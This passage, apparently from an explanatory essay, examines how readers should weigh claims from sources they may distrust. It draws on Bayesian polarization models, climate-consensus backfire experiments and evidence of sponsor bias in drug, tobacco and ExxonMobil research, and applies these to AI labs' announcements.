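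Double counting can also make a reader treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a lab's statements are right four times in five, and a 40 per cent chance that they are right only once in five. The average is 56 per cent, so an announcement is weak evidence for what it claims and should raise the reader's belief in the claim from 25 per cent to about 30. But because the claim seemed unlikely, the announcement also lowers the reader's average trust in the lab to 47 per cent. If the reader applies this lower figure to the same claim, belief falls to 23 per cent instead. To an observer, the reader would seem to have carefully judged that the lab is usually wrong, although the reader never made that judgement. The mistake is easy to make because "that's absurd, so they must be lying, so it's probably false" sounds like a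 chain of three reasons but contains only one.

### Distrusting people because they disagree

In the models so far, people form their initial trust in a source separately from their opinion on the question. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) study what happens when trust depends on opinion. Their example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two camps of doctors with similar aims have access to each other's evidence but discount it.

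In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but at first the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above one half try B a fixed number of times and share the results with the whole group. The others use A, which provides no new evidence because its success rate is already known. O'Connor and Weatherall varied the size of the group from 2 to 20, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100 and the success rate of B from 0.501 to 0.8, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

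The scientists accept their own data but treat everybody else's as uncertain. They update by Jeffrey's rule, a generalization of Bayes' rule for evidence that one isn't sure of. If c is the listener's confidence that the reported evidence E is genuine, then

new belief in H = P(H given E) × c + P(H given not-E) × (1 − c)

The value of c depends on d, the difference between the two scientists' credences, and on a multiplier m, which sets how quickly mistrust grows with disagreement. If p is the probability that the listener gave to E beforehand, the first version of the model sets

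c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

When the two agree completely, c is 1 and the listener takes the data at face value. When d × m reaches 1, c has fallen to p, which means that the report has taught the listener nothing. In this version it falls no further, so listeners ignore anyone who disagrees with them by more than that. The second version removes the floor:

c = max(0, 1 − d × m × (1 − p))

In the second version, c falls below p beyond the same point, so the colleague's report makes the listener think the evidence is less likely to be genuine. O'Connor and Weatherall call this reversal "anti-updating". If m is 2 and p is 0.75, c is 0.875 in both versions when the colleague's credence differs from the listener's by 0.25. When the difference is 0.8, c is 0.75 in the first version and 0.6 in the second.

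Without mistrust (m = 0), every group eventually reaches a consensus, usually the right one. When scientists ignore data they distrust, 50 per cent of all runs with mistrust end in stable polarization, 40 per cent in a true consensus and 10 per cent in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on which settings one includes. The effect of m is more informative. When m is 1 or less, no split lasts, although groups take two or three times as long to agree when m is 1. Above 1, splits become more common as m rises, and more scientists end up with the wrong belief.

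In one example, a scientist with a credence of 0.6 tries B ten times, has seven successes and rises to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 sees the same data but discounts it, so she rises only to 0.45. With full trust she would have reached about 0.68. Both have moved towards the truth, but they now differ by 0.43 instead of 0.3, so she will discount the next batch more heavily. In the first version of the model, the doubters eventually ignore the believers' data and settle at various credences below one half. In the second, that data keeps lowering the doubters' credences, and they finish below 0.01 while the believers finish above 0.99.

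O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that this way of assigning trust is justifiable and widespread, not that it is individually rational. They point out that it is reasonable to take an uncle's political documents less seriously if he also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura. The uncle's belief about quartz is independent evidence of his poor judgement. In the simulation, however, the doubter trusts a colleague less for disagreeing about the question at issue, and this is close to double counting because much of the colleague's confidence comes from data that the doubter has also seen. O'Connor and Weatherall note that strict Bayesian reasoning would give the same results under certain beliefs about colleagues' honesty, but a doubter would need some reason to hold those beliefs.

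### Olsson's simulated debates

People in O'Connor and Weatherall's model share data, while those in Laputa, a simulation program that Angere and Olsson developed, mostly share conclusions. Each person in Laputa has a credence in some proposition and a level of trust in every contact, and speaks up once their credence passes a threshold. In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, Olsson (2013) ran 1,000 groups through ten rounds of discussion with no access to outside sources. All the groups began leaning slightly towards the proposition.

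When people trusted each other and spoke honestly, nearly everyone became almost certain that the proposition was true. The same happened when people distrusted each other and argued for things they did not believe, because listeners in effect inferred the truth from the lies. Groups split when trust did not match behaviour, either because nobody trusted honest speakers or because everybody trusted dishonest ones.

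In one run with two honest people, both lean towards the proposition, but each thinks the other is right only 38 per cent of the time on average. Both argue for it at first, and each takes the other's argument as evidence against it. One loses so much confidence that she begins to argue the opposite. The other, who still distrusts her, takes this as support for his original view. After that, every exchange makes both more confident, and they end up certain of opposite conclusions.

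In his later paper, Olsson discusses a much larger set of Laputa simulations covering 285 kinds of group. All of them polarized to some degree, even when the simulated people could not revise their trust or could not repeat a message without new information. The researchers who ran the simulations concluded that these people were not fully rational, because someone who finds that a peer disagrees should also doubt their own inquiries. Olsson replies that groups split even when nobody makes any inquiries, so the failure to doubt one's own inquiries cannot be the cause. In his account, groups split because people judge a message by whether they expected it and allow for the possibility that a source is systematically wrong.

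The reply succeeds against that particular explanation, but it doesn't show that fully coherent people would split as easily as the simulated ones. Merdes and colleagues' objection, that the model doesn't keep track of how earlier messages tied the claim to its source, applies here too. Laputa also treats everyone in a group as an independent source, even after they have influenced one another for several rounds. Olsson admits that this makes the discussion lose touch with reality after a while, but defends it as a useful simplification and as psychologically realistic. It may well be realistic, but it is still an error and another form of double counting, because the same piece of evidence is counted again each time another person repeats it.

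Olsson also argues that polarization can be good for a group, because the group's average credence in the truth sometimes rises as its members divide. For example, Mary might start with a credence of 75 per cent and John with 10. If Mary then becomes certain of the truth and John becomes certain of the opposite, the average rises from 42.5 per cent to 50, although John's belief is less accurate than before.

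### A few labs and many onlookers

Henderson and Gebharter's example most closely resembles the debate over AI, where a few well-known companies and critics address a large audience that already has opinions about them. Its assumption that the sources are independent fits that debate least well. A critic of an unreleased model usually has to rely on the lab's own account of its tests, so the critic's denial is an argument about the lab's evidence rather than a second measurement. Readers can judge that argument on its merits, which they could not do with a denial that gave no reasons.

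Often the lab and the critic are addressing different claims, and both may be right. Marcus, for example, questioned the capability claim about Mythos, not its CyberGym score. A reader who thinks the two sides disagree about a single claim will feel obliged to choose between them.

Onlookers also have to decide whom to trust before anyone has checked the claims. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who do this by comparing sources' reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe is unbiased. The weaker their reasoning, the more a small bias distorts their trust. Suppose a person's impressions have a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with one side's party line. A perfect source would then have a correlation of 0.1 with those impressions, and a source that merely recites the party line would have a correlation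 of 0.05. The second source would seem half as accurate as the first, although it contains no information. Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing sources from every side does not necessarily help. Someone who judges a lab's claims about frontier models by a few sessions with a chatbot is also relying on weak evidence, so a small bias can distort their trust in much the same way.

Better-informed onlookers may find it easier to tell who is right. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) analyses a listener who has to choose between an expert and a quack with only a rough idea of the truth. The listener can rule out a speaker whose statement is inconsistent with that idea, and the more precise the idea, the more often this exposes the quack. The same debate can therefore leave specialists certain of the answer while the public still can't tell who is right. But the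 speakers in this model care only about being chosen as the expert, whereas a lab also has a stake in what people believe about its product.

O'Connor and Weatherall's model fits AI labs less well. Any of their scientists could try treatment B, and the doubters stay wrong partly because they choose not to. Most people who doubt a lab's claims about an unreleased AI model can't test it until it is on sale. O'Connor and Weatherall also assume that B is the better treatment and that everyone reports their results honestly and in full. The lasting doubters are therefore always wrong, so the result can't be used to argue that people who doubt AI labs are wrong too. O'Connor and Weatherall also discuss work by Holman and Bruner in which one participant's results are permanently skewed. In that work, the group does better when its members can learn to give less weight to a source whose data looks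 wrong. The danger O'Connor and Weatherall identify comes from distrusting people for their conclusions, so it isn't an argument against distrusting a lab for how it has behaved.

Distrust of this sort may also spread from one subject to another. Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi simulated people who judge information by who presents it. Two large camps often formed and disagreed even on unrelated issues, according to Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026). Similarly, among people who follow AI, a person's view of a benchmark score could come to predict their view of copyright or data centres. The simulation shows only that this pattern can arise without a logical connection between the issues.

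Laputa best describes what happens after an announcement, when forecasters and commentators discuss it with each other and nobody outside the company has much new information. The simulated people treat every voice as independent, which can mislead them in this setting. Ten independent reports would raise the wary reader's confidence in the first example to about 94 per cent. If the ten are commentators repeating one press release, it should stay at 27 per cent, where it was after the first report.

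## What did research on climate beliefs find about distrust of sources?

Experiments are needed to test whether distrust splits an audience, because simulations can only show that it could. Climate change is a useful subject for such experiments because most people have heard what the scientists concluded and some distrust the scientists. *Closing the “consensus gap” by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Cook, 2016), a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment that Cook ran with the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. They told some Australian and American participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Among the Americans who most strongly supported free markets, those who saw this message accepted human-caused warming less than those who did not.

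### One message in two countries

An online survey firm recruited 325 Americans and 400 Australians in early 2013, in samples meant to resemble each country's population. Some participants, chosen at random, read a short text with a graphic about the 97 per cent consensus. Cook and Lewandowsky also showed some people a quotation from a distinguished climate scientist, but its effect was small and didn't depend on politics, so they set it aside. They measured each person's worldview with five questions about free markets.

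As news about scientists, the message got through. People who had not seen it put the level of agreement at 57 per cent on average, and people who had seen it put it at 91. The rise occurred among supporters and opponents of free markets in both countries. (The paper's abstract mentions a fall among strong American free-marketeers, but its results and conclusion report a rise.)

Belief in warming itself changed much less. In Australia the message had its largest effect on free-market supporters, so it narrowed the political gap. In the United States the effect shrank as support for free markets rose, and it turned negative among the strongest supporters. Strong supporters who saw the message also trusted climate scientists less. They had apparently accepted that the scientists agreed, but took the agreement as evidence against warming.

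The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. By the paper's measure of effect size, worldview had more than twenty times as much effect on belief as the message did. The difference between the two countries' patterns fell just short of statistical significance for belief in warming (p = 0.06) and just reached it for a related measure, the share of warming and its effects that people attributed to humans (p = 0.04). Each person gave their opinion of warming only once, so the study could not show whether anyone changed their mind. The reversal is a difference between two groups, which Cook and Lewandowsky plotted by fitting a straight line to each. If the message persuaded people on the left and had no effect on people on the right, the two lines could still cross near the right-hand end and look like a backfire.

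An earlier American study by Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that conservatives moved further towards the scientists' view than liberals did. Cook and Lewandowsky suggest the results may differ because van der Linden's team sorted people by party and used a shorter message.

### What the Bayesian network adds

To explain the pattern, Cook and Lewandowsky used a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which each link gives the probability of one thing given another. Their network has four variables: worldview, trust in climate scientists, the hypothesis that humans are causing warming, and the evidence, which is the scientific consensus. Worldview affects both trust and belief in the hypothesis, which together determine the probability of a consensus. Jern, Chang and Kemp had earlier used a similar network to explain a 1975 study in which religious believers grew firmer in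 their faith after reading a report that undermined it. Believers may expect false attacks on their religion, so such a report would give them no reason to doubt it.

Cook and Lewandowsky searched for the eight probabilities that best reproduced the survey answers in each country. They treated people who had not seen the message as the "before" group and people who had seen it as the "after" group. Four of the eight probabilities describe how likely a consensus would be in different circumstances.

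| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists trustworthy, warming human-caused | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Scientists trustworthy, warming not human-caused | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Scientists untrustworthy, warming human-caused | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Scientists untrustworthy, warming not human-caused | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Cook and Lewandowsky stress the figure of 0.84, which they take to mean that Americans who reject human-caused warming and distrust climate scientists still expect those scientists to announce a consensus, perhaps because they suspect them of collusion or groupthink. Australians seem less suspicious, with a figure of 0.48. Cook and Lewandowsky conclude that active distrust among a small number of American conservatives drives the reversal.

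The reversal requires both the 0.84 and the 0.04, because a consensus that untrustworthy scientists would announce whether or not the climate was warming is not evidence. For an American who is certain that the scientists are untrustworthy, the likelihood ratio is 0.04 divided by 0.84, or about 0.05, so the consensus is strong evidence against warming. For an equally distrustful Australian, the ratio is about 1.9, so the consensus is evidence for warming.

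Few people are that certain. At the top of the American free-market scale, the fitted network gives a 28 per cent chance that the scientists are trustworthy and an 18 per cent chance that humans are causing warming. The probability of a consensus is 0.24 if humans are causing warming (0.28 × 0.77 + 0.72 × 0.04) and 0.61 if they are not (0.28 × 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.84). The ratio of these probabilities is 0.4, so learning of a consensus lowers belief in human-caused warming from 18 per cent to 8. If untrustworthy scientists were equally likely to reach a consensus in both cases, with 0.84 replacing 0.04, belief would rise from 18 per cent to 22.

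The 0.04 is hard to explain. It implies that dishonest scientists would almost never agree on human-caused warming if it were real, but would usually agree on it if it were false. A hoaxer has no obvious motive for that. Cook and Lewandowsky had expected this part of the network to matter little, since few people both distrust climate scientists and accept human-caused warming. For the same reason, the survey probably provides little evidence about what the number should be. The survey also had no question about whether people expected a fake consensus. The network therefore shows that an anti-reliable source could account for the American answers, but it is weaker evidence that these Americans actually saw climate scientists that way.

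### Defending a view or judging a source

Many psychologists would instead explain the American result as directional motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike regulation don't want warming to be real and reason their way to the answer they want. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* that most of the climate evidence cannot distinguish this from reasoning that aims at accuracy.

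The argument starts from a simple Bayesian model in which a person's new estimate is an average of their old estimate and the new information, weighted by their confidence in each. Suppose two people think humans cause 30 per cent of recent warming, and both read a report that puts it at 90. If they were equally confident in the report and their old view, they would move to 60, but both give their old view four times the weight and move only to 42. One has long doubted that scientists are neutral and would have given the same weight to a report with the opposite conclusion. The other gave the report less weight because its conclusion was unwelcome. Only the first is trying to be accurate, but a survey would record 42 for both.

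A person who avoids news outlets that accept climate science may want to protect a belief, or may honestly think those outlets are unreliable. Researchers sometimes assume that anyone who rejects a scientific report must have a motive other than finding the truth. Druckman and McGrath consider this a mistake, because the person may disagree with the researcher about which sources are credible.

A weighted average always falls between the old estimate and the new information, so this simple model does not allow a reversal. A motivated reasoner could still reverse by thinking up enough counterarguments to outweigh the report. Druckman and McGrath point out that an accuracy-seeker could also reverse, in a situation that the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins described. A person may overhear a well-informed speaker advising people whose interests oppose that person's own.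 The sensible response is then to do the opposite of what the speaker advises. A Republican who hears a Democratic politician recommend a climate policy to Democrats might reason this way without any wish to protect a belief.

Cook and Lewandowsky's result has two possible explanations. Free-market supporters may have rejected the message because they already distrusted scientists, or they may have disliked the conclusion and trusted the scientists less as a result. The network links worldview to trust and would fit the answers equally well in either case. The lower trust among Americans who saw the message is also ambiguous, because an implausible claim can make a source less credible to someone who reasons consistently as well as to someone who resents the claim.

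An experiment can separate the two explanations if it changes people's goals. Druckman and McGrath describe one by Bolsen and colleagues, who told participants about a 2007 American energy law and varied which party seemed to endorse it. People generally supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The effect disappeared among people who had been told they would have to justify their position. This suggests that goals matter, although the study covered only one law, and some participants may have been showing support for their party without believing what they said.

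Druckman and McGrath add that nearly all the climate studies that report a backlash measured support for policies. People can exaggerate their opposition to a policy in the hope of influencing the politicians who read polls. Cook and Lewandowsky measured a belief about the world, so their result is more relevant to forecasts but also more unusual.

### Learning about scientists from what they agree on

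In the earlier models, a reader uses a report to judge both the claim and its source. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, tested whether people do this with a scientific consensus. If 97 per cent of scientists agree, they may all have been skilled enough to find the truth, or they may be biased and would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

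The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. Each participant imagined five levels of agreement among climate scientists (50, 75, 90, 97 and 99 per cent) and reported at each level how likely human-caused climate change was. Participants also rated the scientists' skill, meaning the chance that an unbiased scientist could discover the truth, and their bias, meaning the chance that a scientist would state an opinion whatever the evidence. They gave separate ratings for scientists who agreed with the consensus and those who did not.

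In the control group of 847 people, each extra percentage point of consensus raised belief in climate change by 0.24 points on average, so going from 50 to 99 per cent would raise it by about 12. People who heard of greater agreement also tended to see the scientists who agreed with the consensus as both more skilled and more biased, by 0.15 and 0.11 points for each percentage point. Democrats and Republicans began with very different beliefs but changed them in broadly similar ways.

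Orchinik and colleagues estimated that 45 per cent of the effect on belief came through changed opinions of the scientists, mainly of their skill. This share is uncertain. It was 40 per cent in a further study of 521 people and only 9 per cent in another of 1,446.

Individual responses varied a good deal. In the control group, 26 per cent of people on the whole believed less in climate change as consensus rose. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 per cent, 54 per cent of people lowered their belief. Some of them may have found 99 per cent too good to be true, and people who lowered their belief did tend to lower their opinion of the scientists' skill as well. But a two-point change in consensus should move the average person's belief by only half a point on a 100-point scale, and nobody can place a slider that precisely. If people's answers varied at random, about half of the changes would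 be downward. The 26 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, though it is based on how people said they would respond to imaginary surveys.

The study's other two groups are relevant to Druckman and McGrath's problem because the researchers tried to change the scientists' credibility directly. One group read a paragraph about the long history of climate science. Across all levels of consensus, its belief in climate change was about 2.4 points higher than the control group's (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 4.4), and it rated the skill of scientists who agreed with the consensus slightly higher. The other group read about the institutions that restrain bias in science, and the effect on its belief was less certain. People who were only refusing an unwelcome conclusion would have had little reason to respond to the history, so the result gives some support to the view that credibility matters. The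 effect is small, though, and the history of a science is also indirect evidence for its findings.

### How often corrections backfire

A 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler popularized the idea that unwelcome facts strengthen the beliefs they contradict. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. *Processing political misinformation* reports that Nyhan and Reifler saw this effect in 2005, but that the correction worked as intended when they tried again in 2006. The paper also found no such effect in two experiments of its own.

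Wood and Porter (2016) ran larger tests in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, enrolling more than 10,100 people in five experiments on 52 issues. They chose polarized issues on which a backfire seemed most likely, but none of their corrections reliably produced one. Poynter (2016) reported that in an early version of the work, covering 36 issues, they had found a backfire on only one, the Iraqi weapons. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives.

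Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, also found no backlash in three experiments. One experiment surveyed 2,122 Americans roughly ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. About two-thirds saw graphs from an invented study for or against gun control, and a control group saw no information. On average, neither supporters nor opponents of gun control moved away from the evidence. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a minority who did. For example, if nine people in ten rose by 3 points and the tenth fell by 10, the average would still rise by 1.7. Such a minority should make people's answers more spread out, so they also compared the spread with and without the information and found it was about the same.

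The people who first warned of the backfire effect have largely changed their advice. Cook and Lewandowsky described backfires in a 2011 handbook for communicators. The later edition, Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, describes them as only occasional and advises against withholding a correction for fear of one. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence*, Nyhan (2024) refers readers to his own article on why the effect does not explain how long political misperceptions last. Some of the original findings may be measurement errors. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* repeats two suspicions that Swire-Thompson and colleagues raised in 2020: most of the studies that found backfires measured belief with a single question, and participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

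*Descriptive norms can “backfire” in hyper-polarized contexts* describes an exception: a message about other people's behaviour, tied to Donald Trump, that backfired among Democrats who preferred Joe Biden. The first result was not strong (p = 0.027), and the researchers set out to repeat it with 990 people. Such a message encourages people to behave like a group they may dislike, so they can move away from that behaviour without changing their beliefs about the facts.

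Most of these tests sorted people by whether they would dislike the information, but in the Bayesian models a reversal depends on how much people distrust the source. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this, because it asked 10,527 people how much they trusted climate scientists. The 97 per cent message raised estimates of the consensus by almost half a standard deviation, and belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.1 standard deviations. People with little trust in climate scientists showed no reversal. They raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their estimates had started lower.

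That comparison concerned what people thought scientists believed. Većkalov and colleagues did not report whether people with low trust also became more convinced of climate change itself. The Americans in Cook and Lewandowsky's study had also accepted the consensus figure, while apparently becoming less convinced of warming itself. The 27-country study therefore doesn't directly contradict the American result. Its samples were also younger and better educated than the public, and only 362 participants were American.

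Large experiments on climate beliefs almost never found groups moving away from the scientists' position, as they should have if a large share of any audience treated unwelcome reports as evidence for the opposite. People usually seem to give unwelcome reports less weight instead. Većkalov and colleagues note that when a left-leaning and a right-leaning person start from the same estimate of the scientific consensus, the left-leaning person tends to move further, but both move towards the scientists. Two forecasters who read the same lab announcement will probably also move in the same direction by different amounts, unless one has an unusually low opinion of the lab.

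### From a scientific consensus to a company's announcement

A scientific consensus is much harder to explain away than a company's report on its own product. Suppose that speakers who have coordinated always announce that a claim is true, while speakers who haven't reach near-unanimous agreement half the time if it is true and never if it is false. If a reader sees a 5 per cent chance of coordination, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 10.5 in favour of the claim. At a 50 per cent chance, the ratio is 1.5. Climate scientists work for thousands of separate institutions in rival countries, so a reader has to imagine an enormous conspiracy, or a very uniform groupthink, to put the chance at 50 per cent. The staff of an AI lab share an employer, unpublished test results and a press office, and a reader can put the chance that high just because the lab has a product to sell.

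It would therefore be unfair to equate people who doubt AI labs with people who reject climate science, because a lab is closer to an oil company that publishes its own climate research. The comparison also means that people who trust the labs cannot cite several statements from one company as a consensus, however many of its employees agree.

The difficulty Druckman and McGrath describe applies to AGI timelines in much the same way. When a sceptic barely reacts to a record benchmark score, an observer can't tell whether the sceptic doubts the lab or dislikes the thought of AGI arriving soon. A believer who accepts the same score may trust the lab for good reasons, hope that AGI is near, or have money invested in it. Asking either of them for a probability won't reveal which explanation is right.

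The American free-market supporters may also have reasoned coherently and still ended up further from the truth. Peer-reviewed studies support the 97 per cent figure, and the scientists were not faking their agreement. If Cook and Lewandowsky's network describes these people correctly, they were already wrong about climate scientists before they saw the message, and updating by Bayes' rule from that assumption made their beliefs about the climate less accurate. Cook and Lewandowsky leave open whether it could be rational to expect a manufactured consensus. A forecaster can be just as coherent and just as wrong in assuming that a lab makes its boldest claims when it has least to show, or in assuming that it would never do so.

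## How often does industry-funded research favour its sponsor?

A forecaster deciding how far to trust an AI lab can look at industries that have long funded research on their own products. The evidence is best for drugs, because companies and public bodies both run trials of similar treatments.

The broadest count is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical research. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as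 likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. The pattern is less consistent than these averages suggest. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of abdominal surgery, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery. Five found an association with positive results and six did not.

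A ratio of 1.27 could mean that companies run biased trials, or that they pick better drugs to test. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 10 per cent of those that don't. Independent trials would then be favourable 50 per cent of the time, and company trials 1.27 times as often, or 63.5 per cent of the time. If companies test equally good drugs and all their extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, their trials must favour 37 per cent of those drugs. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result would fall from 9 to 2.4. But if company trials are as accurate as independent ones and companies choose more promising drugs, the likelihood ratio stays at 9, and a reader should be more confident in a drug that a company has chosen to test.

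Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry bias exists and that the standard checks on a trial's methods cannot explain it. Company trials did no worse on random allocation or follow-up, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug). This kind of comparison cannot rule out that companies back better drugs. Ruling that out would require a list of every trial a company ran, including the ones that failed.

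### How the results become more favourable

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a list of the trials companies use to seek approval for their drugs. A company must register the trials it intends to rely on, state its methods in advance and later submit the results, including the raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and searched for the matching journal articles.

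The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published as positive. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, three were published as unsuccessful, and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51 per cent positive. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

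The 11 misleading articles show how a failed trial can be presented as a success without anybody inventing data. A trial measures many things, and the company has to tell the FDA beforehand which one is the main test. In all 11 cases the drug had failed that test, and the article put a favourable result in its place. Nine left out the failed result altogether.

A company can also secure a favourable result before a trial begins by choosing what to compare its drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial may be accurate, but it cannot show that the drug is better than a competitor's. An AI lab has similar freedom in choosing which rival models to include in a table of scores.

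Finally, researchers can make results look more favourable when they write them up. In the Cochrane review, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98), although only six papers had examined this. Readers can avoid this problem by relying on the numbers instead of the conclusions, but they cannot do this for unpublished trials.

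### What a favourable article is worth

Turner and colleagues' counts imply that a journal article presenting a trial as a success is about 3.2 times as likely to appear if the trial succeeded on its main test as if it did not. Such articles appeared for 37 of the 38 trials that succeeded (97 per cent) and 11 of the 36 that did not succeed (31 per cent). Applying this likelihood ratio to another trial assumes that the FDA's verdicts were correct, that the reader knows nothing else about the trial, and that it resembles these 74.

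A reader who started out 51 per cent confident that the trial had succeeded, matching the true share of successes, should have moved to 77 per cent on seeing the article. That is a clear move towards the claim, though well short of the near certainty a trusting reader might feel. Since 37 of the 38 successful trials were reported as successes, the article would have been evidence against success only if all 36 of the other trials had been reported as successes too. If 35 of them had been, it would still have been very weak evidence for success.

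The absence of a published article was much stronger evidence. Only one of the 38 successful trials was unpublished, compared with 22 of the other 36, so a missing article had a likelihood ratio of about 0.04. Few doctors would have known that an unpublished trial existed, but one who did, and could find no report of it, should have put the chance that it had succeeded at about 4 per cent.

The drugs also outperformed placebo in the FDA's complete data, though by less than in the journals. The average difference was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.35. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the companies' motives that the drugs did nothing. Taking a quarter off the published figure would have been about right on average, though the exaggeration varied from 11 to 69 per cent between drugs.

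Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 successful trials were published as successes. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven were published as unsuccessful, six were not published, and two were pooled in a single article that used a different statistical method to reach a favourable result. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report was about 7.5, although this figure is very rough because it depends on two trials. The average effect was exaggerated by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

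Between the two sets of drugs, medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 American law required them to register trials and report the results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have achieved much of it anyway.

### Tobacco and the limits of distrust

Tobacco research has a far worse record. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were written by authors with links to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the odds that a review would find no harm were 88.4 times as high if an author had such links. The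 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but no other factor examined was associated with the conclusion.

BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-linked authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which confuses odds with probability. It also reported that 94 per cent of industry-linked reviews found no harm, which implies about 31 such reviews and 75 others. Ten of those 75, or 13 per cent, found no harm. Industry-linked authors were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm, which is still a large difference.

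Passive smoking is harmful, so the 94 per cent is how often these authors declared it harmless when it wasn't. If it had been harmless, they could have said so at most 100 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of their verdict was at most 1.07. A reader who gave a 20 per cent chance to passive smoking being harmless should have moved to 21 per cent at most. The same authors would probably have been at least as willing to call it harmless if it really was, so even here the right response was to ignore the reviews rather than to believe the opposite.

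The industry may have chosen authors who already doubted the danger, in which case its money did not change their views. That would matter in judging the authors' honesty, but it would not change the ratio. The type of paper may also matter, because the author of a review decides which studies to include and how much weight to give them, while a single trial with a method fixed in advance leaves less room for such choices. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry mainly wanted to create controversy about the risks of its products, and it could do so by paying for favourable research and criticising the rest.

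### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

A company's public position can be misleading even when its own research is good. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the oil company's scientists. Twelve of these documents and papers, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperatures. The scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

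Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, and counted it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of statistical error. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) were accurate. Some documents gave several projections for different levels of emissions, and when they counted each graph or table as one projection, ten out of 12 (83 per cent) were accurate. On a scale where 100 is a perfect forecast and anything below zero is worse than assuming no change, the company's own models averaged 72. The warming forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen gave to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66.

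In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, nevertheless wrote that people did not yet have "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". Two of the three researchers have helped as experts in lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns to sell those companies' shares, so they are not neutral either. But they tested documented projections against temperature records, and a reader who distrusts them can repeat the test.

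ExxonMobil's scientists were therefore much more reliable than its executives. The scientists forecast warming about as well as independent ones, while the executives cast doubt on it, which the company would presumably have wanted whether or not the world was warming. Anyone who trusted everyone at the company equally would have believed the chief executive too much or the scientists too little. AI companies also have researchers who write technical reports and executives who give interviews, and a reader can reasonably trust them to different degrees.

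### Funding and tone at university energy centres

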